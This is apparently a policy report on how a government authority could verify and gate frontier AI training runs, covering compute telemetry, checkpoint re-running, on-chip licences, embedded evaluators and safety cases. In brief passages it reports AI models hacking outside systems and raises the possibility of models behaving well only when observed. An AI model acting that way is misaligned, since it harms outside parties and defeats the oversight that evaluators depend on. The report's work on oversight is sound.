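Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, which is inference, and a lab can run these attempts on one group of chips and the weight updates on another. Even a perfect classifier would label the first group's work as inference, although those chips were helping to train a model. It would also label the work of chips that generate synthetic training data as inference. Ansari warns that inference may become so important to improving models that regulators can no longer rely on the distinction.

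To decide whether inference belongs to a training run, the authority needs to know where the output goes, because text generated for training can stay inside the data centre instead of going to customers. The authority could compare the amount of text the chips generated with the amount the lab sent to customers, and ask the lab about any large surplus. A surplus would not prove that the text was used for training, since the lab's own staff and AI agents also use its models, but the lab would have to account for that use.

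Reinforcement learning also complicates checks on the approved run. In ordinary pretraining, the authority can require the lab to use the training data in a random order, which makes it much harder to fake a convincing record. Baker and colleagues point out that this safeguard does not work when the model generates its data during training. The lab would have to log each attempt, the version of the model that made it and the reward it received. The authority could then re-run a sample of the attempts as well as the weight updates.

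### Watching and limiting the network

A network tap copies some of the data that chips exchange during a large training run, and the authority can compare the copies with the work the lab declared. Taps on the links between chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues consider them very difficult to install because the links are proprietary and carry about a terabyte a second. Links between servers are slower and more accessible, but a tap on a 100-gigabyte-a-second link would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the authority would have to save random samples. It would also need to determine from those samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program, and that problem is still unsolved.

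*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler place for the taps, at the connection between the data centre and the outside world. A device there would send the authority only a hash of each piece of traffic, which is a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data changes at all. The lab would keep the original data and later have to produce whatever pieces the authority selected. Passive optical splitters would let the lab confirm that only hashes reached the authority.

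Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would provide the record of customer traffic needed to investigate surplus inference, and make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network. But it would not detect the training itself, and the lab could still use the model inside the building.

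The authority could also limit the connections between chips. One proposal would allow fast links only within a fixed group, or pod, and keep traffic beyond the pod below one gigabyte a second. Suppose the applicant had to divide its 300,000 customer-serving chips into pods of 64. At 40% utilisation, one pod would take about 12 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a lab would need to use many pods together to complete a large run, and the slow links would make this inefficient.

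Ansari rates speed limits built into chips as speculative, but limits on a data centre's external network equipment as achievable in the near term. Both will become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Ansari also found no analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training without disrupting lawful work. For now, slow links between pods would be a useful obstacle, and inspectors could check them by looking at the cables and switches.

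### Re-running parts of the approved run

None of these measurements shows that the approved run used the declared data, code and amount of compute. For that, the authority can repeat parts of the run:

1. Before training, the lab sends the authority hashes of its code, its settings and the rule for choosing data.
2. At the end of each segment, the lab saves a checkpoint and sends its hash, which the authority dates.
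3. The authority then chooses segments at random, when the lab can no longer change the record without changing the hashes.
4. The lab loads the data and the starting checkpoint for each chosen segment onto a computer that both sides trust.
5. That computer repeats the training and compares the result with the lab's next checkpoint.

The checkpoint must include the optimizer state, the running totals that training uses to decide the next change to the weights. Even then, *OVIG* (2026) notes that repeating an honest run may give a slightly different result, because chips and software can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The authority can allow a small difference, but a dishonest lab may be able to exploit this allowance.

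The lab can remove the difference by fixing the order of every calculation. *ReplayAudit* (2026) did this for models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters and reproduced all 2,100 training steps exactly. The method made each step about 9% to 13% slower. The same slowdown would add 8 to 12 days to the applicant's run and cost about $125 million to $180 million in chip time. The applicant's model would have more than 140 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, so the lab should show that it can repeat training steps exactly on part of its cluster before the authority relies on this method.

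The authority doesn't need to repeat the whole run. If a share p of the segments is false, checking k random segments finds at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 1% of the applicant's logged segments are false. Checking 300 of them finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the run has 10,000 equal segments, each takes 10^23 FLOP, so 300 of them take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3% of the run. The authority would need about 9,600 H100-equivalents for 90 days, which would cost roughly $41 million.

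Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for checking, because the probability of catching a false segment depends on how many segments are checked and what share are false, not on their length. The table is based on an assumed checkpoint size of 12 bytes for each of the model's two trillion active parameters.

| Segments in the run | Length of each | Compute to re-run 300 | Storage if the lab keeps every checkpoint |
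|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 minutes | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 240,000 terabytes |
| 100,000 | 78 seconds | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 million terabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 8 seconds | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 24 million terabytes |

Storage soon becomes a problem, but the lab does not have to keep every checkpoint if the run is exactly repeatable. It could send a hash of a checkpoint every 78 seconds and keep one checkpoint in ten. When the authority chose a segment, the lab would start from the nearest saved checkpoint, recreate the missing one and show that its hash matched the one sent earlier. The lab would do more computing, but the shared computer could be much smaller.

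Using the same formula, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that when only 0.1% of records are false, it takes 3,200 checks to have a 96% chance of finding one. That would mean repeating nearly a third of the applicant's run if it were divided into 10,000 segments, but only 0.32% if it were divided into a million.

Random checks can miss a false training record if only a few of its segments are false. Baker and colleagues describe records assembled from parts of different training runs, in which only the joins are wrong. If a record of 10,000 segments had one bad join, checking 300 segments at random would find it only 3% of the time. The authority should therefore also run a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights or checking whether each checkpoint has memorised the data the model supposedly just trained on. It must also inspect the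 code, because a program could reproduce the expected weights without training the model. Researchers have done only limited testing of these safeguards.

Checking more segments does not reveal work missing from the log. The authority can choose only from the segments that the lab recorded, so all 300 checks could succeed while a secret run continued on the other 300,000 chips. To find that run, the authority has to compare the chip-hours in the lab's logs with the chip-hours that the lab's chips could have supplied, and then investigate the difference with power readings, network records and inspections.

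### Protecting trade secrets

A lab will resist giving officials its weights, training data and code, because a rival or a foreign government could then steal them. Baker and colleagues propose running the sensitive checks on a "trusted cluster" that neither side controls alone. The authority would supply and operate the computers, so the lab could not tamper with the tests. The lab would control the surrounding room, supervise the operators and stop them from taking data out. The cluster could take in large files but send out only a short answer, such as whether a segment matched.

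Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, could play a similar role. It keeps data encrypted except while an approved program is using it, and the chip signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Ansari reports that existing versions for AI chips do not yet cover work spread over several chips. For now, they suit a small test better than a run on 320,000 chips.

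Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, and even some of its weights. But their own classifier worked almost as well after they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. The authority should collect readings at the lowest useful rate, analyse them on site and export only the alarms.

A zero-knowledge proof would go further, letting the lab prove a statement about a secret file without revealing the file. In principle, a lab could prove that it had followed every step of the declared training, but the proof takes far too much computation for a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a much smaller image-recognition network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cut the time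 to about 17 to 31 seconds a step, but only by limiting training to small add-ons to a model.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a property of the finished checkpoint instead. The lab commits to the weights with a code like a hash, the authority chooses test material, and the lab proves how well the committed model performs on it. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, creating the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. On day 69, the applicant could use this method to prove its checkpoint's loss without revealing the weights. The proof would not establish how much compute the lab had used or whether it had a stronger checkpoint elsewhere.

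### Chips that enforce a licence

If AI chips recorded their own work securely, the authority could drop many of these indirect checks. Each chip could sign a certificate describing the code and data it had used, and keep a count of its certificates so that the authority would notice if the lab deleted one. The chip could also count its operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but their designers meant them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

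A chip could enforce the authority's refusal as well as record its own work. In one design, the chip generates a random number, and the authority issues a licence by signing that number together with the number of operations the chip may perform. The chip checks the signature and counts down the operations as it works. When none remain, it stops until it receives a new licence. In another version, it slows to 1% of its normal speed instead. The owner cannot reuse an old licence because each signature is valid only for the random number it was issued for.

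This would suit permission granted in stages. On day 60, the authority could give each of the applicant's 320,000 chips an allowance of 3.1 × 10^20 operations, or about 10^26 in total. The chips would stop at the first checkpoint even if the lab wanted to continue. But a simple counter would count inference as well as training, so the chips could not serve customers during the tests either. The authority might issue a separate licence for inference, on condition that the lab first divided the chips into pods with slow links between them.

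Ansari cites estimates that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. The applicant would also have to replace all 620,000 of its existing chips, which would cost about $15.5 billion at $25,000 per chip. A flaw in the hardware might be impossible to repair after manufacture. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD.

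A government that could refuse to renew the licences on another country's chips could shut down much of that country's AI industry, and Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might make the licences more acceptable, but nobody has worked out the details. Within one country, the authority would need to protect its signing keys from theft and have a way to renew licences quickly if its own systems failed.

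### What the authority could use now

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers, three of them technical and three dependent on people. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so using several would provide backups. Ansari rates the readiness of hardware methods only. The table compares the two sources and adds the tests published since Ansari's April 2026 ratings.

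| Layer | Ansari's rating | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Needs research, though ordinary telemetry is usable with a cooperative operator | Rahman and Tajdari got high accuracy, but assumed that nobody had tampered with the counters |
| Network taps | No separate rating; a related device that monitors all of a chip's traffic needs research | Cankaya and colleagues published a design but no prototype |
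| Power and other sensors, combined with re-running | Power meters usable now for rough detection; proof of training needs research | Good results with probes on one chip and with re-running models of up to 14 billion parameters; building-wide detection tested only in simulation |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence (three layers) | Not rated | None of the new technical tests covers these |

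In April, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari did so in June, and Gargiulo and Kulp followed in September with a sensor that the operator does not control. Detection held up better than a sceptic might have expected, but the experiments are tiny compared with a frontier cluster. International proposals have relied more on people than on such technology. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven would put inspectors on site and only three would re-run declared work.

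In the applicant's case, the authority could start with cloud records, telemetry and its own power meters. It could also require dated hashes of every checkpoint and re-run a few hundred short segments on a trusted cluster. Together, these would give fairly good evidence about the approved run. The evidence about the other 300,000 chips would be weaker, because the unexplained share could easily exceed 1%. Slow links between pods would help, as would inspectors who could talk to the staff and examine the equipment.

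Where doubt remains, Koopmanschap and Barten would power the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. This is easy to verify with a meter, because a chip without power cannot compute. But switching off the applicant's training cluster for the ten-day stop would cost about $150 million in lost chip time, so the authority should offer the lab a choice between shutting the chips down and using them to serve customers in small, disconnected pods under close monitoring.

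## Putting inspectors inside the lab

Meters and checkpoint hashes can show how much the applicant's chips computed and whether the logged run took place. They reveal little about why the lab did something or what it intends to do next. The authority therefore needs inspectors who can read the lab's plans, watch the work and talk to the staff.

### What people can find that instruments cannot

A lab's plans appear in research roadmaps, chip bookings and arguments between colleagues long before they affect its power use. If the applicant were preparing to finish a refused run abroad, an inspector might see the draft lease months before any chips moved. A test on a few dozen chips is too small to notice among the applicant's 620,000, but there is usually a code change, a write-up or a colleague who remembers it.

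Internal use of a model is also hard to judge from outside. During the waiting period, a sensor would register both permitted safety work and forbidden capability research as inference. An inspector could compare the usage logs with each team's projects and then ask the engineers what they were doing.

Staff often know about problems that the lab has not reported. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff also know where practice departs from policy. For example, a policy may require someone to review every alert, but the night-shift engineer may know that alerts go unread until Monday.

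Inspectors can miss things too. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own engineers noticed the traffic but did not understand it at first, and an inspector might not have either.

### Four kinds of inspection

Resident inspectors work at a site full time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.70) give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid plant staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived. The main danger is that a resident comes to see the plant as its managers do, so the commission normally limits a posting to seven years.

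Scheduled audits are cheaper than short-notice challenge inspections and work well for checking documents, but they give the lab time to prepare. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a challenge inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no country has ever used this power. One likely reason is that a demand amounts to a public accusation. An AI authority could choose some sites by lottery so that a visit would not imply suspicion.

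Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work in the lab with nearly the same access as employees. They can know more about AI than a government inspector, but their rights come from a contract with the lab.

| Type | Access needed | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspector | Compute schedules, training logs, code, project messages and private interviews, every day | The government, which can recover the cost through fees | The authority | The authority |
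| Scheduled audit | Policies, sampled code and logs, records of who used which checkpoint, pre-arranged interviews | Usually the lab | Usually the lab, perhaps from an approved list | Depends on the law or contract |
| Challenge inspection | The suspected cluster, its logs and checkpoints, related messages, and whoever is on shift | The authority | The authority | The authority |
| Embedded evaluator | Most of what the lab's own risk team sees, including checkpoints, code, messages and staff | The evaluator's donors or the lab | At present, the lab | The evaluator, subject to the lab's redactions |

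Who picks the inspector probably matters more than who pays. A lab can safely pay for its own inspection through a fee that the authority collects and spends. If the lab picks the inspector, even one funded by a donor has a reason to please the lab.

### How embedded evaluation stands

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

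AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what such access should involve. Evaluators should see the same information as senior staff doing comparable risk assessments, speak to employees one on one and communicate directly with the company's board. They should control their own conclusions, with time-limited redactions allowed to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. A lab should not be able to retaliate by suing them or cutting off their funding.

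On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers for AI. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
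2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

No regulator can enforce the accord. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", but until those exist, only a committee of a company's own board is responsible for making that company comply. An evaluator who found the controls inadequate could report it but could not stop the company from proceeding.

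Anthropic went further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The fullest account of the terms is a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, unless it approves an exception, information about its models' architecture. It says that architecture usually has little relevance to risk and that a leak would do great damage. Withholding it may be reasonable for a risk review, but a gating authority needs the number of active parameters to check a run's size.

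Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, they see only what a narrow question requires and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and may publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in defined categories and the evaluators can comment on whether these were justified. METR has the highest level, with the same publication rights and far more access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic decides what falls into the redaction categories.

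The redactions can be extensive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to keep them from the public, but not from a gating authority bound to secrecy.

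Funding remains a problem. METR took no payment for that assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly. The company would prefer a pooled fund or government money in the long run, but neither exists yet. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He says each assessor gets access chosen for a particular study. METR, for example, will study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This study is useful, but it would not reveal a run that OpenAI had left out of the agreement.

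Critics doubt that any of this amounts to oversight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last problem is the most serious, and METR could not fix it by behaving better. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the donors and former lab employees behind many evaluators. Some of those evaluators follow a common independence standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the standard omits recent employment and pending job offers, and cannot stop a lab from using future access as leverage. An authority would remove much of this pressure if it assigned evaluators itself and barred them from joining the lab for a few years afterwards.

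Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature while companies make few standardised claims that an outsider could verify. A permit would partly solve this by requiring the applicant to state how much compute it will use, which data, and who may use each checkpoint. Inspectors could check all of that, but they could not check in the same way a claim that the model is safe.

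### Whether staff can speak freely

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

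The public evidence does not show who is right. Either way, the dispute is damaging to an inspection system, because employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably tell the evaluator less.

OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, limits how Apollo can use such conversations. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours, but they also let it delay or weaken the findings that only staff could supply. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, which is a better instruction,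 though a future manager could withdraw it.

Interviews are much more likely to uncover an undeclared training run if staff are candid, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 200 people work on the applicant's training teams, ten of them know about an undeclared run, and inspectors interview 40 people chosen at random. The chance of interviewing at least one of the ten is about 90%. But if each of the ten has only a one-in-five chance of revealing the run when interviewed, the inspectors' chance of learning about it falls to about 34%. Doubling the number of interviews would raise that to about 57%. Increasing each person's chance of revealing the run to one in two would raise it to about 66% with no extra interviews.

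The law should let any employee give a cleared inspector any information about a covered run, even if their employment contract forbids it. Inspectors would choose whom to interview and hold the interviews in private. They would include some employees picked at random along with those who had asked to talk, so that managers could not tell who had asked. Employees would need legal protection against retaliation for talking to inspectors, but the lab could still punish an employee who gave the same material to a rival or a newspaper. Inspectors would also need to face penalties for leaks, since otherwise the lab could fairly object.

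### Lessons from Iraq and Boeing

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what countries declared. Its model for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), focused routine inspections on declared nuclear material at agreed points. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, and accounted for the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

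After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991) gave the inspectors much wider powers. Information from a defector helped them find the enrichment equipment. In September 1991, a team found papers on weapon design in a Baghdad building, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days when they refused to hand over the papers. The IAEA then wrote the *Model Protocol Additional* (1997), which requires countries that accept it to describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if the research uses no nuclear material. It also lets inspectors enter any place on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection.

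The applicant's other 300,000 chips are like the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and limiting inspectors to the approved run would repeat the old mistake. But uranium is easier to police than AI training because it leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, whereas a deleted experiment leaves no such trace. The IAEA also works with a fixed estimate of how much material a bomb requires, while algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model. Finally, Iraq accepted the wider powers after losing a war. A domestic authority can make access a condition of the licence, but an international one would have no such leverage over a major power.

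Aircraft inspectors sometimes work for the company they inspect. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every aircraft design, so it lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) examined this arrangement after two crashes had killed 346 people. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated wrongly. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond in four seconds, and Boeing did not share the result with the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this delegated work reported undue pressure.

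Congress kept the delegation, but the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act (2020) requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do the work and forbids a manufacturer to stop them from communicating with the agency. Both rules would suit AI. METR's staff are already more independent than Boeing's were because Anthropic does not employ them, but Anthropic, rather than a government, chose them.

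The FAA had detailed rules for aircraft, decades of accident records and a finished aeroplane to test before passengers boarded. An AI inspector has few agreed tests, and the model may do harm while the lab is still training it. Delegating inspection to the lab's employees is therefore riskier than it was in aviation, because the authority would have no settled standard for checking their judgment.

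### Checking limits on research

If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability, the authority may eventually have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. Scher lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, without taking a position on which research to ban.

Research is hard to monitor because many useful ideas need little hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s could perform that much computation in about four days, and no known method could find every cluster of that size. Monitoring is easier for now because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers need bigger and more visible tests. It also helps that the people able to advance the frontier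 probably number in the tens of thousands, but that advantage will disappear if AI systems take over the research, because a hidden project would then need only chips.

For a lab that has declared itself, Scher proposes several checks that inspectors could combine:

- The lab registers research plans before starting, which makes it harder to pass off a violation as an accident.
- An AI system screens code and experiment logs and shows a human inspector only the suspicious parts.
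- Five or more employees from different divisions periodically attest that no banned research is under way.
- Outside testers look for improvements in a model that the declared research cannot explain.

Attestations would be cheap and could start at once, but anyone determined to cheat would find five people willing to sign. Automated screening could cover far more material than people can read, and Scher rates automated methods as the best for declared labs. But inspectors would have to confirm that the screening covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI. For secret projects, Scher expects more from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

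The most useful check at a gate is a review of the training code of every large run for undeclared methods. A small hidden team might invent a better algorithm, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and the authority already watches those. When the applicant submits its final design on day 50, inspectors could ask where each new method came from and see the experiments behind it. If the applicant could not account for a method's origin, inspectors would have strong grounds for a wider search.

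Scher warns that governments might use these powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. A domestic law could limit the monitoring to work devices and declared projects, and require a warrant for anything else.

### Inspecting the applicant's run

The plan below follows the applicant's licence timetable. It assumes the authority places resident inspectors at the lab, assigns outside evaluators to work with them, and keeps a separate team for challenge inspections.

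| Stage | What the inspectors do | What would justify a wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, days 0 to 60 | Compare the application with compute schedules, research plans and earlier test results; interview 40 staff in private; review the code for undeclared methods | A chip booking or experiment missing from the application |
| First stage and stop, days 60 to 79 | Watch the launch; confirm on day 69 that training has stopped; list every copy of the checkpoint and everyone with access | A missing copy, or a team still training from it |
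| Rest of pretraining, days 79 to 160 | Read training logs and incident reports; visit the 300,000 customer-serving chips without notice | Chip-hours or staff time that nobody can explain |
| Post-training, days 160 to 183 | Sample the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning; ask staff about unexpected behavior | An incident that the lab discussed internally but did not report |
| Waiting period, from day 183 | Compare the model's usage logs with each team's work; repeat some interviews | Use of the model to improve its successor |

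The evaluators should test the model together with the software that turns it into an agent. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that this software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the checkpoint alone on day 69 could therefore understate what the lab's own engineers can do with it.

Inspectors should be able to search messages about the run, including deleted ones, but not employees' private accounts or the lab's legal advice. The lab should keep the messages for at least a year after the waiting period, because an investigator may not know what to look for until something goes wrong.

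A team of twelve full-time inspectors and evaluators would be twice as large as the one Anthropic has let in. At an assumed $500,000 each per year, the team would cost $6 million a year, less than half what it costs to leave the training cluster idle for one day. It would be harder to find twelve people who understand frontier training and do not want to work at the lab.

A resident who found one of the problems in the table would report it to the authority the same day. The authority would decide whether to halt the run, since a mistaken halt would be expensive. If the authority refused permission on day 79, the residents would stay, and the challenge team would visit the applicant's other sites at once, before anyone could move the checkpoint or agree on a story.

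## Deciding whether to approve when the lab knows more

By day 79 of the applicant's timetable, the authority has the inspectors' findings, the re-run segments and the test results from the first checkpoint. It must decide whether the lab may use the other 90% of its planned compute. The lab has trained similar models before, knows far more about this one than the officials do, and gains from approval. Drug regulators face a similar problem, but a drug company can test the finished drug on patients before asking to sell it. The lab can only estimate what its finished model will do, so the evidence would have gaps even if the lab were completely honest.

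### What the lab must show at each stage

A lab cannot prove that a model is safe in the way it can prove how many chips it used. A more realistic standard is that a competent sceptic with the same access would put the remaining chance of serious danger below a stated level.

| Decision | What the lab must show | What happens if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60: train to 10^26 FLOP | Test results for its strongest existing model, a forecast range for the new one, and safeguards to match | The authority judges the plan by the top of the forecast range |
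| Day 79: train the rest | Checkpoint results compared with the forecast, an explanation of any dangerous behavior, and a revised forecast | The run stays stopped, or continues only to 5 × 10^26 |
| Day 183: start internal use | Tested monitoring of the model's actions, limits on its access, and staff able to shut it down | The model stays in an isolated test environment |

The authority would write the day 183 requirement into the permission it grants on day 79, so that the lab bears the burden of proof for internal use too.

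When the evidence is uncertain, the decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic illustrates. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose a rule stopped further training once progress reached twice the earlier rate. On this evidence, neither the lab nor the authority could show whether progress had reached that limit. The run would stop if the lab bore the burden of proof and continue if the authority did.

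### Fixed limits, safety cases and expert judgement

A fixed capability limit is a test result that stops training automatically. The lab knows the limit in advance, and a court can easily check whether the authority applied it correctly. OpenAI has used such a limit on itself. In August 2026 it paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal tests showed the model had crossed a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided what to pause.

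Labs can also change their own limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic revised its safety policy to drop its commitments to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable while the science is changing so fast, but under a gate the authority, not the lab, should exercise it.

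Limits also stop being useful once models score near the maximum on the tests behind them, because those tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. This happened to Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research. By its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff to make that judgement, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

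A safety case is a structured argument that an activity's risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. Its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Another is that if it had gone unnoticed, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends much more on the first claim than on the second, so a reviewer can concentrate on the first.

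Laying out the claims also shows how doubt accumulates. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim help, but much less if they share a weakness. Anthropic offers four reasons for believing that it has not missed severe misalignment, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. If models had learned to behave well only when observed, several of those reasons could fail at once.

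The main danger of a safety case is that its author starts by assuming the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and missed dangers a careful study would have found. The authority should therefore pay a separate team to write the strongest case against approval, using the same evidence.

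Somebody still has to judge between the two cases. Experts can consider evidence that neither a fixed limit nor the lab's argument covers. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. That approach is sensible for a model already in use, but an authority deciding before a training run could not wait for later evidence.

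The three methods work best together. Fixed limits would determine when a lab must submit a full safety case, and a panel of experts would then decide whether the case holds. If the panel refused permission, it would have to name the claim that failed and the evidence that could support it. This would make the refusal easier to defend in court and give the lab something definite to work on.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

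METR's reviews in October and November 2026 are the best available evidence of how well outsiders can judge a lab's case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker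 than the public evidence suggested.

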